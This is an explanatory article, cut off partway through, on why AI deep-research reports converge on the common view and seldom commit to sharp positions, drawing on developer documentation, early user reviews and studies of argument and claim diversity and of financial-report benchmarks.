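# Why AI deep-research reports sound alike and seldom take a sharp position

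## What deep-research reports are and what readers complain of

A deep-research system is an AI agent that plans searches, reads many sources and writes a long report with citations. An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses a tool, such as a search engine, takes in the result and picks its next step. Google released a deep-research system in December 2024, OpenAI followed in February 2025, and Anthropic described its own that June. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) promised a report "at the level of a research analyst", drawn from hundreds of online sources in 5 to 30 minutes. People use these systems to analyze markets, check a company before a deal, review literature and research large purchases.

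Many readers who find the reports useful also find that the reports repeat the common view, give every side a paragraph and leave out the claim a good analyst would have made.

### From a question to a report

Google developers Sridhar and Selvan (2025) explain the steps in *How Deep Research Works* with a question they used while building their system. They asked what it takes to get an athletic scholarship for shot put and how to get one. The user wanted to know the required grades and throwing distances, but ordinary chatbots tended to give advice on finding the answer, such as talking to coaches, finding out how far to throw, and keeping their grades up.

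The system first drafts a research plan, which the user can edit. It breaks the question into parts and decides which it can research at the same time and which depend on earlier findings. Then it searches and opens pages. Partway through the developers' example, it has found the qualifying standards for Division I, the top tier of American college sport, but nothing on Divisions II and III, so it searches for those next. A page can also be on topic without answering the question. A search for the best roller coaster for children turns up a list of the ten best roller coasters, with nothing on whether children can ride them, so the plan has to allow for another search.

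A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. As findings accumulate, Google's system keeps the fullest material for recent tasks and reduces older ones to selected research notes that it can look up again. At the end, the model writes a report that may run to thousands of words. The user can see both the pages the system read and the smaller set it used.

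In every example in the talk, the agent looks for a missing fact. None of the examples has two experts who interpret the same facts differently. That hardly matters for shot put, where the throwing standard can be looked up, but it matters a good deal for a disputed question. An agent that plans its research by looking for gaps can treat the dispute as another gap and fill it with a paragraph.

Some systems divide the work among several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one such design. A lead agent makes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the system cuts off the context window at 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then starts several sub-agents, typically three to five at once, and gives each an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and limits on its task. On the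 shot-put question, one might research the throwing standards, another the academic requirements and another the money. Each sub-agent searches on its own and sends back its findings. The lead agent merges them, decides whether more searching is needed, and writes the report. A citation agent then adds sources to the claims in the finished report.

Anthropic's engineers wrote that "the essence of search is compression". Their sub-agents condense what they read before passing it on, so the lead agent writes largely from summaries. If a sub-agent leaves out an unusual argument, the lead agent may never see it.

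Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, estimates that a typical task takes about 80 search queries and 250,000 tokens of input, at least half of which the model has already processed once. The more thorough version, Deep Research Max, may use 160 queries and 900,000 tokens. Most tasks finish within 20 minutes. OpenAI's product still followed much the same steps in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can now edit the plan, restrict the search to chosen websites and interrupt the work to change its focus.

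### Training and grading

A report's character depends on the model's training as well as on these steps. A language model first learns to predict enormous quantities of raw text. All later training, called post-training, shapes how the model answers people. In one common method, people are shown pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer in each. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score answers, and developers use its scores to train the language model.

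Long reports are hard to score because they seldom have a single right answer. Developers therefore often write a rubric, a list of requirements that a grader checks a report against. The grader is often another language model, called an AI judge. For its deep-research model, OpenAI mixed tasks that have a known answer with open-ended tasks that come with rubrics, and used a reasoning model to grade them. According to Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, training aims to reduce invented facts and "maximize report quality", which leaves open what counts as quality.

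Anthropic has published the criteria an AI judge used to test its research system. The judge checked whether the claims match the sources, the citations match the claims, the report covers everything the user requested, the report relies on primary sources, and the agent used its tools sensibly. These criteria are reasonable, but a report could meet them all without containing an idea that is new to its reader.

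### What early users reported

*The danger of relying on OpenAI’s Deep Research* (2025), an economics column published in The Economist eleven days after the tool's launch, called the problem the "tyranny of the majority". It argued that the system draws on the ideas people discuss or publish most often rather than the best ones. It also said the system favours data from newspapers and other easy sources over better figures that are behind a paywall or take longer to find.

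The column gives two examples of this happening to ideas. The first is American income inequality. Unless the user directed it otherwise, the system assumed that inequality has soared since the 1960s. That is the conventional wisdom, but the columnist wrote that many experts think inequality has stayed flat or risen only a little. The second is Adam Smith's "invisible hand", which most people take to be about the benefits of free markets. A 1994 paper by Emma Rothschild of Harvard University demolished this reading, in the columnist's judgement, but the system repeated it despite having information about her work.

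Economists still argue about inequality, and much of the argument is over how to count taxes, benefits and income that never appears on a tax return. The columnist has therefore shown that the answer left out a live dispute, but not that the system backed the wrong side. The invisible hand case is more informative. The dissenting work was available to the system, so the problem must have arisen between having the information and writing the answer, not in the search. Both cases come from one journalist's trial of one product, and the column includes no count of how often the problem arose. It does suggest that users can get the minority view by asking for it, though that helps only those who already know it exists.

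The columnist also found the prose "leaden", even after asking for something livelier. Another early user wrote on a discussion forum that the first reports seemed unusually dense, with something pertinent in every sentence, and quite unlike ordinary chatbot text. Once the user got used to the system's phrasing, the reports read like any other AI output, wordy for the number of ideas in them, and skimming was enough to get the gist. The user allowed that plenty of human writing has the same fault. This is only one person's impression, but it points to a real difficulty in judging these reports, because a fluent, well-cited page looks full of ideas until the reader has seen several others built the same way.

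The developers saw some of this themselves. Sridhar and Selvan thought their product might be as good as an analyst at the consultancy McKinsey, and their next goal was to make it as good as a partner. By that they meant it should go beyond gathering and synthesising information to identify the implications and the most interesting patterns.

Other early critics objected that the reports were wrong or incomplete. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *The Deep Research problem*, checked a sample report from OpenAI's own launch page. It gave the iPhone's share of the Japanese smartphone market as 69%. One of its two sources had shown no such figure for more than a year, and the other led back to a survey that found 36%. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *The shallowness of Deep Research*, asked for a table of published antibody measurements after vaccination and got a sparse one, although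 a paper from Kucharski's own group contained hundreds of measurements. These faults are serious, but they have little to do with sameness, because a report's accuracy doesn't determine how original it is.

### What the reports do well

The Economist's columnist advised readers to keep using the tool, even at $200 a month, and called it "astonishingly good" at detailed summaries with sources. The columnist thought a ten-page paper on David Ricardo's theory of rent, requested by the economist Tyler Cowen, would have been a respectable addition to any textbook. Despite the errors, Evans estimated that an expert who had to produce a 20-page report could do a couple of days' work in a couple of hours, including corrections.

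*Is Deep Research deep?*, by the economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2025), is the fullest favourable account. Quiggin was drafting a book against pro-natalism, the view that low birth rates call for action, and had to read a lot of literature outside his field. In a typical query, he asked whether theorists of the demographic transition (the historical shift from high to low birth and death rates) had expected population to stabilise. The long answer amounted to "mostly yes". He had the system supply identifying codes for each reference, found the references immediately, and checked the abstracts of articles and reviews of the books to see that the summary was fair.

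Quiggin called this a big time-saver compared with Google Scholar, which can miss parts of a literature that the search terms don't cover, and sources such as United Nations reports. But he also said "it's still just doing summarisation".

He wanted the common view, because he was asking what a group of theorists generally believed and meant to supply the book's argument himself. The Economist's columnist was worried about people who earn their living by seeing what others have missed. For them, a summary of the common view is only the start of the work. The two verdicts are compatible, and much of the difference between them comes from what each writer needed.

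### Four claims inside one complaint

When people say a dull official document was "written by a committee", they mean that several people with different views all had to sign it. The members cut whatever any one of them cannot accept, add a sentence for anyone who insists on one, and end up with a text that all of them can live with but none would have written alone. Readers who say the same of an AI report may mean any of at least four things, each of which can be true while the others are false. We can tell them apart using The Economist's question of whether income inequality in the United States has risen since the 1960s.

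**The reports resemble one another.** Checking this claim requires comparing several reports. If twenty people put the same question to various deep-research systems, and most of the reports cite the same statistics, list the same causes in the same order and reach the same conclusion, the claim looks true. Some overlap is expected, because twenty economists working from the same data would overlap too. Homogenisation therefore means that separately produced texts are more alike than comparable human texts would be. One measure of this is the unique rate, the share of arguments in a group that no other argument in the group substantially repeats.

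**Reports omit rare views.** Readers can see this problem in a single report. A report on inequality, for example, might leave out the argument that inequality has barely risen after taxes and benefits, or give it only half a sentence. A distinctive claim is a claim or analysis that few sources or writers on a question make. A system can lose one by never finding it or by averaging, which means merging differing sources within one report into a middle or majority view. If the report also says that economists agree when its sources don't show this, it has produced a false consensus. Omitting a rare view is not always a fault, since many are rare because they are bad.

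**The positions are weak.** A report of this kind sets out both sides fairly and concludes that the answer depends on the measure. It lacks stance strength, which is how firmly a text commits to one side, whichever side it is. In The Economist's inequality example, the system took the majority side without hesitation, so the example supports the claim about rare views and, if anything, counts against this one. OpenAI admitted at launch that its system often failed to convey uncertainty accurately, which is a different fault from excessive caution. A report can also be full of rare views and still take a weak position, if it lists six schools of thought without choosing among them.

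**Structure and prose follow a template.** The inequality report opens with a summary, has sections on trends, causes and policy, puts a table in the middle and ends with a balanced outlook. A report on small nuclear reactors from the same system has the same structure and many of the same phrases. Two reports with identical headings could still disagree about whether inequality has risen at all. But readers notice headings and phrasing before they notice arguments, so someone who has seen the same structure ten times may conclude that the ideas are the same without having compared them.

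## How far AI-written answers resemble one another

Most research on sameness in AI writing covers chatbot answers and short essays rather than deep-research reports. This research is still the best place to start, because the same kind of model writes the reports. Researchers can also often compare AI essays and short answers with what people wrote in response to the same question.

### Five models in an old newspaper debate

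*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares essays by five AI models with essays that people wrote on the same questions. It uses 195 questions and 1,039 human essays from Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ran until 2018, in which several invited writers answered the same question in a few hundred words each. It also uses 61 forums from Boston Review, a magazine that commissions longer replies, typically 1,150 words, to a lead essay. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7, and none could search the web. Because most of the human essays were written years before the AI ones, the researchers dropped questions whose answers change quickly.

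Each model wrote essays under three conditions. In the plain condition, it received only the debate question. In the diverse condition, it had to write a set of essays at once, one for each human writer in the debate, and vary the essays' claims, support and structure as widely as possible. In the guided condition, it received a sketch of one human writer's main argument, background and tone, and had to write the essay from that person's perspective.

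One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. Given only the question, all five models typically argued that people should maintain the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility, a goal they said social anxiety and marketing encourage. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same. Another wanted more and better hand washing. One traced the obsession to the nineteenth century and said advertisers have kept it alive since. Another argued that standards of hygiene depend on culture. One described religious purification as a search for the sacred, and another argued that suburban attempts at control are futile because peace comes from accepting life's mess.

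There is nothing wrong with the AI answer, but all five models gave it. The models typically made the same arguments as one another, and these were ordinary human arguments. In the newspaper debates, 77% of the models' main arguments substantially overlapped with something at least one human writer had argued.

### How to count unique arguments

To measure this, Kim and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, pick out each essay's main argument and supporting arguments, then judge every pair for overlap. As a check, two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand. The model agreed with each researcher 93% of the time on whether two arguments substantially overlapped, and the researchers agreed with each other 90% of the time.

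A plain count of unique arguments depends on the size of the group, since every extra writer is another chance of a match. The unique rate therefore gives the share to expect if every group had the same number of arguments, *m*:

$$U = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}, \qquad s_i = \binom{n-1-d_i}{m-1} \Big/ \binom{n-1}{m-1}$$

Here *n* is the number of arguments in the group, and *d*ᵢ is the number of other arguments in the group that match argument *i*. If a random sample of *m* arguments includes *i*, *s*ᵢ is the chance that it contains no match for *i*. The unique rate *U* is the average of *s*ᵢ over the group.

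Suppose nine people answer a question. Two make the same argument and the other seven each make their own. To compare them with five models, we imagine drawing five of the nine people at random. The seven arguments made by only one person are unique in any sample. If one of the two people who agree is drawn, the sample also includes four of the other eight people, so there is a 50% chance that the other is among them. The unique rate is then (7 + 2 × ½) / 9, or 89%. Without this adjustment, it would be 7/9, or 78%, and the people would look less varied only because there were more of them. Five models that all make the same argument have a unique rate of zero.

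| Unique rate | People | AI models, plain condition |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |

With five models in a debate, 3.4% means that one of them broke away from the others in at most about one debate in six.

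The figures for supporting arguments come from a smaller set of debates, 16 from each publication, and compare essays that make the same main argument. They are perhaps more interesting, because people who agree on a conclusion often have different reasons for it. Human writers tended to use specific examples, such as Hurricane Sandy to show what happens when a city neglects flood protection. The models more often appealed to unnamed research or to a general principle, such as the independence of crime laboratories from the police.

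The guided condition made little difference. When the researchers gave one model sketches of different human writers in turn, including each writer's conclusion and background, only 18.4% of its supporting arguments were unique on average. The models' reasons were still less varied than the writers' own.

Two features of the study's design probably make the gap in main arguments look larger than it would be in everyday use. First, editors choose people for a debate because they will disagree, so nine experts chosen at random would overlap more than the nine in the study. Second, the researchers drew several essays from each model but compared only one main argument per model, which left out the occasional unusual essay. I doubt that these features account for a difference as large as 65% against 3%, but they are reasons not to expect the same figures in other settings.

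Another worry is that the models had seen these old debates in training. Kim and colleagues looked separately at the six most recent Boston Review forums, from May 2025 to February 2026, and still found a gap, with 84.0% of human main arguments unique against 35.6% of the models'. Six forums is a small sample, though, and only Gemini's training is known to have ended before all of them.

The researchers also stress that they measured how distinctive an argument is, not how good it is. The essay on grace and suburban mess may well be the most memorable of the nine, but the one on hand washing would be more useful to a health department. Automatic graders tend to prefer the common arguments, and that preference may sometimes be right.

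### Asking for variety

In the diverse condition, the share of each model's own main arguments that were unique rose to 45% for GPT, 53% for MiniMax, 58% for Claude, 63% for DeepSeek and 82% for Gemini, which was well above the human writers' 65.3%. The comparison slightly favors the models, because a model that writes all its essays in one go can avoid repeating itself, while people who write separately can't avoid repeating one another. Still, the results show that the models can produce more than one main argument.

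The models were worse at finding the arguments people had made. A typical model produced only about half of the distinct main arguments people had made in a debate. The five models together produced 73.9%, and most of the arguments they missed were rare. They found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

Depending on the model, between 40% and 52% of the AI arguments matched nothing that any human writer in the debate had said. In the cleanliness debate, for example, one model argued that sterility puts a barrier between Americans and authentic human connection. The overlap figures don't show whether such an argument is a new idea or filler. The average debate also had only about five human writers, so many reasonable arguments that people could make are missing from the human side.

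People usually ask a deep-research tool a question once and get one report, so their use is closer to the plain condition than to the diverse condition.

### Counting claims instead of arguments

Deep-research systems can search the web, but the models in these debates could not. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested models with and without search results. They also counted individual claims about the world rather than arguments. They asked 27 models, released between November 2022 and August 2025, about 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They worded the prompt for each topic in 200 different ways, such as a request for an essay. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and the researchers then grouped claims as having the same meaning if each implied the other.

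To turn the groups into a score they borrowed a measure from ecology, Hill-Shannon diversity:

$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group *i*. Suppose a model makes four different claims about the Berlin Wall. If it makes each of them equally often, *D* is 4. If it makes one of them 70% of the time and the other three 10% of the time each, *D* falls to about 2.6, so the output is only as varied as if the model made two or three claims equally often. A score twice as high means twice the variety, which makes results easy to compare.

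Answers became more varied over the three years in every model family except Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. This was a better result than the researchers had expected from earlier work. GPT-5's answers were more than five times as varied as those of GPT-4o, released a year earlier.

This is consistent with the newspaper debates, where models newer than GPT-5 still converged. A model can learn to mention many more facts about hygiene and still conclude that Americans should wash their hands and worry less about the rest.

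Every model's answers were still less varied than the results of a plain web search. The top 40 Google results for a topic scored 3,110 on average, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the best of the models. The true gap is probably larger, because the search results were a less complete sample of the web than the answers were of a model's output. However, 40 web pages have about 40 authors, and we should expect them to make more varied claims than one model answering the same question 200 times. The comparison is still the right one for a reader choosing between search results and a chatbot.

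Scores also rose when Wright and colleagues supplied extracts from the top 20 search results before a model answered, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The average increased by about 657, from 940. This is the most encouraging result here for deep-research systems, which do far more searching. But the models received at most 1,000 tokens of extracts and did not have to merge dozens of pages into one report, so the gain may not carry over.

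The benefit of retrieval also depended on what the search found. Topics connected with the United States gained more than those connected with most other countries. Across countries, retrieval helped more when the search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers searched from the United States, which may have left some countries with thinner material. They warn that the benefit could disappear if AI-written pages fill the web.

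Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Without retrieval, medium-sized models had a Hill-Shannon diversity of about 910, small ones about 219 more and large ones about 186 less. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same statements. I think errors could also explain the difference, because small models make more of them and Hill-Shannon diversity counts false claims the same as true ones. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of its models, so it is unclear whether the pattern extends to the systems most people use.

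### Similar compared with what?

In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The models gave Euclid's proof every time, although mathematicians know at least 200 others. When asked a hundred times for a text about a famous physicist, the models named only about 6% of the physicists on Wikipedia's list, and Einstein came up most often.

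Kirsten and colleagues accept that a standard answer is often the useful one. They worry about users who want alternatives, and about what happens when many people receive the same few examples. This seems right to me, but we also need a baseline for how similar people's own answers would be. If you asked ten mathematics teachers for that proof, many of them would surely give Euclid's too. Without that baseline, we can't say how much of the narrowness comes from the model and how much from the question.

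In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known study in this field, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and drew 50 answers from each model to each request. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that software computes from texts so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Two texts whose lists point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated texts score close to 0.

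Jiang and colleagues report detailed results for 25 models. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and some answers shared wording. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". In the best-known example, the 25 models wrote 1,250 metaphors about time, and the researchers reported that these formed "just two primary clusters", one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

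Jiang and colleagues compared the 0.8 similarity with that between answers to different requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request from almost any writer would score above that baseline. An introduction to an invented religion has little in common with an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air, while two answers to one request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ.

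Schaeffer and colleagues therefore went back to the original study's data and looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Contradictory sentences can also score high on this measure. In an example from Wright and colleagues, one sentence calls Claude Shannon the father of information theory, another denies it, and their similarity is 0.94.

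Some of the effect remains. In the original study, 61% of answer pairs from the same model scored above 0.8 even under settings meant to increase variety, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The difference is real but much less dramatic than the gap between 0.8 and 0.1.

The two clusters do not survive. Jiang and colleagues had seen them on a chart that squeezed the embeddings into two dimensions. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and 12 topics, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. They then had a model read each metaphor and record what it compared time to:

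- In 750 new answers, a river appeared in 80.5% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares overlap.
- In 2,150 answers from the original researchers, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%.

The rest were thieves, sculptors, glaciers, candles and many others. One metaphor dominates even more than the description of two clusters implied, but the answers also include many unusual ones, which a better prompt might bring out. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so the famous example made answers look more alike than most of the other topics would have.

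The river is a very old human metaphor for time, and perhaps most people would choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot with paid contributors, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that most were AI-written.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found a way around this. Volunteers had already written answers to many open-ended prompts for a public dataset called OpenAssistant. The researchers took 390 of these prompts in 13 languages, most with about three human answers, and gave them to 23 models. Average similarity was:

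- 0.657 between different people
- 0.750 between different models
- 0.857 between repeated answers from one model

People's answers to the same prompt score about 0.66 for similarity, so most of the raw similarity among AI answers isn't caused by AI. Still, the models' answers were more alike than the people's in 12 of the 13 languages, all but Basque. Asking a different model also produced more variety than asking the same one again.

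Three people per prompt is a small baseline, and all 23 models had freely downloadable weights, so the leading commercial systems are missing. The AI answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. Cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's. Davey and colleagues did not run that check when comparing different models, the comparison that matters most here.

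Two studies of creative work also found less variety among models than among people. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after controlling for the structure of the answers. For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), researchers asked models to play writers with the same backgrounds as a group of real ones. The best simulation, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, recovered 75.3% of the real group's diversity.

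### Which of the four complaints this evidence supports

The complaint that the texts resemble one another has the strongest evidence. Wherever researchers collected human answers to the same questions, the models' answers were more alike than the people's. The difference is enormous for main arguments and modest for the similarity of whole texts. I would put more weight on the arguments, since readers who complain that every report makes the same point are objecting to its argument rather than its vocabulary.

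The evidence that reports omit rare views is only suggestive. A 350-word essay has room for just one thesis, but a report of several thousand words could include all nine of the cleanliness writers. The best hint is that the models had the most trouble finding arguments that only one person had made, even when they were asked for variety.

The evidence moderately supports the complaint about weak positions, since AI essays took a strong stance less often than human essays, though most still did. In the 97 newspaper debates with clear sides for and against, 76.1% of the human essays took a strong stance, compared with 63.4% of the AI essays. When Kim and colleagues asked the models for diverse essays, that figure rose only to 66.4%. The AI essays also favoured the proposition more often than the human essays did (56.1% against 49.7%). The stance labels came from a model and are a little unreliable,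 since the one researcher who checked a sample of 20 essays agreed with the model on 70% of them. Research reports could easily take weaker stances than these essays, because they don't invite an opinion the way an opinion essay does.

Kim and colleagues also tested for a template by labelling each paragraph's role in the argument. AI essays were more likely to open with their thesis. They followed a paragraph of support with a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for human essays, which more often continued with another paragraph of support. Asking for diverse essays hardly changed the pattern. But paragraph roles are hard to label. Two of the researchers gave a paragraph exactly the same labels only 54.2% of the time, and the model's labels matched the version they agreed on 51.3% of the time. The direction of the difference fits what readers report, but I wouldn't rely on the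 exact percentages.

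## What comparisons of deep-research reports show

Deep-research reports leave more room for varied arguments than the debate essays did. The best comparisons of these reports with human work come from finance, because banks and brokers publish thousands of reports covering the same kinds of questions about different companies.

### Majority and minority questions

In the largest comparison, *RubricAtlas* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues sorted 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions into 99 types, such as reports on the operations and value of oil and gas producers. A typical type had about 30 reports. Language models then listed the questions each report addresses and matched equivalent questions within each type.

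This produced 921 questions. The researchers call a question "consensus" if more than half of the reports in a type address it, and "differentiating" if fewer do. There were 503 consensus questions and 418 differentiating ones.

One majority question about oil and gas producers is which capabilities give a company an advantage over its peers, and whether the advantage can last. Of the 21 reports in that group, 14 address it. To get full marks, a report must do three things:

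- name the capabilities and give figures that a reader can check
- compare the company with named rivals on the same measures
- explain what could sustain or erode the advantage

The researchers split these requirements into nine yes-or-no checks. A report that uses an industry average instead of named rivals gets no credit for the comparison.

Ten models then worked as deep-research agents with identical search tools. Each wrote 98 reports, one per request. The prompt barred them from using other institutions' conclusions as evidence, so they could not just borrow an analyst's argument. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored the reports out of 100.

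| Agent | Majority questions | Minority questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Opus-5.5 | 67.1 | 54.2 | 12.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.4 | 51.1 | 16.3 |
| Mimo-V2.6-Pro | 65.8 | 51.1 | 14.7 |
| Mimo-V2.6-Flash | 65.5 | 51.8 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.1 | 50.4 | 15.7 |
| Hunyuan-4-Preview | 64.6 | 49.9 | 14.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 67.3 | 47.8 | 19.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 59.4 | 43.1 | 16.3 |
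| MiniMax-M3 | 60.9 | 41.7 | 19.2 |

All ten agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on the minority questions than on the majority ones, and their scores were also further apart. Doubao matched Claude on the majority questions but trailed it by more than six points on the minority ones, so a test of only the standard analyses would have made the two look equally good.

A second judge, GPT-6-luna, scored the reports 8 points lower on average but placed the same four agents at the top and the same three at the bottom.

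### What the experts leave out

AI reports omit the less common analyses, but human reports omit a great deal too. For a typical type of report, a single expert report covers only 54% of the questions. Some reports had narrow aims, which lowers the figure, but even full reports on a company typically covered only 73%.

Experts also address the minority questions less often, by definition. A typical majority question appears in 68% of the expert reports of its type and a typical minority question in 28%, a drop of 40 percentage points. The average drop for the agents is 16 points.

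The two sets of figures measure different things, so they don't show that the agents are more adventurous than the analysts. The human figures count whether a report takes up a question at all, while the agents' scores count how many checks a report passes. An agent could take up every minority question, answer half of each and score 50. Scoring the expert reports against the same checks would give a fair comparison, but the published scores are for the agents only.

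Wang and colleagues also screened the minority questions for analytical depth, so the agents may have scored lower because of the questions' difficulty rather than their rarity. The questions are not very rare either. A typical one appears in eight reports from six institutions, and the researchers dropped most questions that fewer than three reports addressed. The test therefore has little bearing on claims that only one analyst makes, which many disappointed readers are looking for.

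The checks also don't cover the reports' conclusions. If ten agents all compared an oil company with its rivals, their scores would not depend on whether they reached the same verdict or different ones.

Three reports by human experts, chosen at random, cover 79% of the questions in their type on average, and ten cover 96%. Each analyst leaves out about half of the questions, but they leave out different ones, so a client who reads several reports keeps learning. Part of this variety arises because the reports in a type cover different companies, and an analyst has little reason to discuss refinancing for a company with no debt. The study scored each agent separately, so it doesn't show how much several agents would cover together. If ten agents together covered little more than one does, a second report would add almost nothing to the first.

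### The same template for every company

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reports on 25 large American companies. The researchers, who work at the bank JPMorganChase, collected 100 professional reports from two firms, which they call A and B, and had deep-research products from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity write reports on the same companies and quarters.

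The researchers read the results closely and found that the agents applied a generic forecasting template to every company and left out the measures that matter for a particular business. In their Apple example, the professional report forecasts iPhone unit sales and revenue. It also connects flat revenue to customers who had bought early and to expected price rises for the iPhone 17. The AI report's table has only total revenue and operating margin, so it would suit almost any company. For a bank, the missing measure might be the net interest margin, roughly what the bank earns on loans minus what it pays for deposits.

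The valuations differed in a similar way. For a company with a large search business, a professional report estimated a share value of $175 if antitrust action damaged that business and $266 if it kept its dominance. An AI report gave a single price target of $210. The AI report gives a definite number, so it isn't timid in the way readers complain of, but the professional report has more of a point of view because it identifies the event on which the value depends.

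Investors pay analysts to notice what the market has missed, because a company's share price probably already reflects what everyone believes about it. Haque and colleagues found that most of the AI reports described more than they analyzed, and that their reasoning came mostly from the sources they cited.

The researchers also had GPT-5 grade the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). For analytical depth, Firm A averaged 3.73 and the agents between 2.40 and 3.00. Firm B averaged 2.28, barely ahead of the agents, which averaged between 2.08 and 2.24 on reports written in Firm B's format. Whether AI reports look shallow depends a good deal on which professionals we compare them with, and plenty of human research is shallow too. On the quality of assumptions, Google's agent scored slightly higher than both firms.

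I would treat the template finding as a careful observation, since the researchers illustrate it with examples but don't count how many reports left out which measures. Their prompts also gave the agents each firm's report structure, so the matching sections aren't evidence of the agents' own habits. But that doesn't explain why the agents filled those sections with such general measures. These were 2025 products, and newer ones may do better.

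Generic reports sometimes guided investors better than professional ones. Six months later, shares had moved in the direction of the four agents' buy and sell recommendations in 62% to 77% of cases, compared with 53% for Firm A and 83% for Firm B. The agents wrote their reports after the professionals had published. They were told to use only sources from before that date, but may still have drawn on some knowledge of later events.

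### Running the same prompt again

Studies that ran the same prompt more than once found little overlap in the reports' sources or in the things the reports named. This suggests that deep-research systems don't have one standard report for each question.

In October 2026, Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, reported what happened when they gave Google's agent one cybersecurity prompt ten times. From each report they extracted the web addresses it cited and the named entities it mentioned, such as organizations, hacking groups, products and attack techniques. They compared every pair of reports using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items that two lists share divided by the number of different items on the two lists combined:

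$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

The median report named 162 entities, and the median overlap across the 45 pairs was 0.12. Two reports of that size would have this overlap if they shared 35 entities, because together they would name 162 + 162 − 35 = 289 different entities, and 35/289 is 0.12. In that case, 22% of each report's entities (35 out of 162) would appear in the other, not 12%.

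The cited web addresses overlapped far less. Their median overlap was just over 0.01, so a second run replaced nearly all the sources. The median report cited 79 addresses, and two reports of that length that shared only two addresses would have an overlap of 2/156, or 0.013.

The overlap was highest for hacking groups and geopolitical actors, where a few names are well known, and close to zero for security products and techniques, where there are many to choose from. The tenth report still added new entities at almost the same rate as earlier ones.

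Romanov and Niederer (2025), in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, ran a similar test on three products, with three runs each. They asked for research articles on decomposition, a way of prompting a model to split a problem into smaller ones. On average, the reference lists from two runs overlapped by 31% for ChatGPT, 23% for Claude and 9% for Gemini. The nine reports cited 157 different papers. Only three papers appeared in all nine, and 86.6% were cited by only one of the three products.

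The prompt asked for "a number of" articles, without asking for the most important ones, so many different lists would have been good answers. All three products still drew most heavily on research about AI and language processing, even though the prompt also asked for a section on the life sciences. This shared emphasis is reasonable, because most work on decomposition appears in AI and language processing. It shows that two lists can share few papers and still represent much the same literature.

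Neither study has a human baseline, so we can't tell whether an overlap of 12% is high or low for independent reports. Two librarians given the same request would also return different lists, and two security analysts would choose different products as examples. The 12% overlap does show that the system doesn't reproduce one fixed report.

### Different sources, similar reports

Sharma and Suchdev (November 2026) examined sources and judgements together in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*. They had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, over the next five years. One agent used an OpenAI model and the other an Anthropic model. One version of the prompt asked for special attention to long-term growth, another asked for special attention to resilience, and a third stated no priority. Each agent ran each version six times, producing 36 reports.

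The OpenAI agent reused sources far more than the Anthropic agent did. On average, two of the OpenAI agent's reports shared 44% of their sources, and 94% of its citations went to the same nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings. The average overlap for the Anthropic agent was 5%, and its 18 reports cited 391 different sources.

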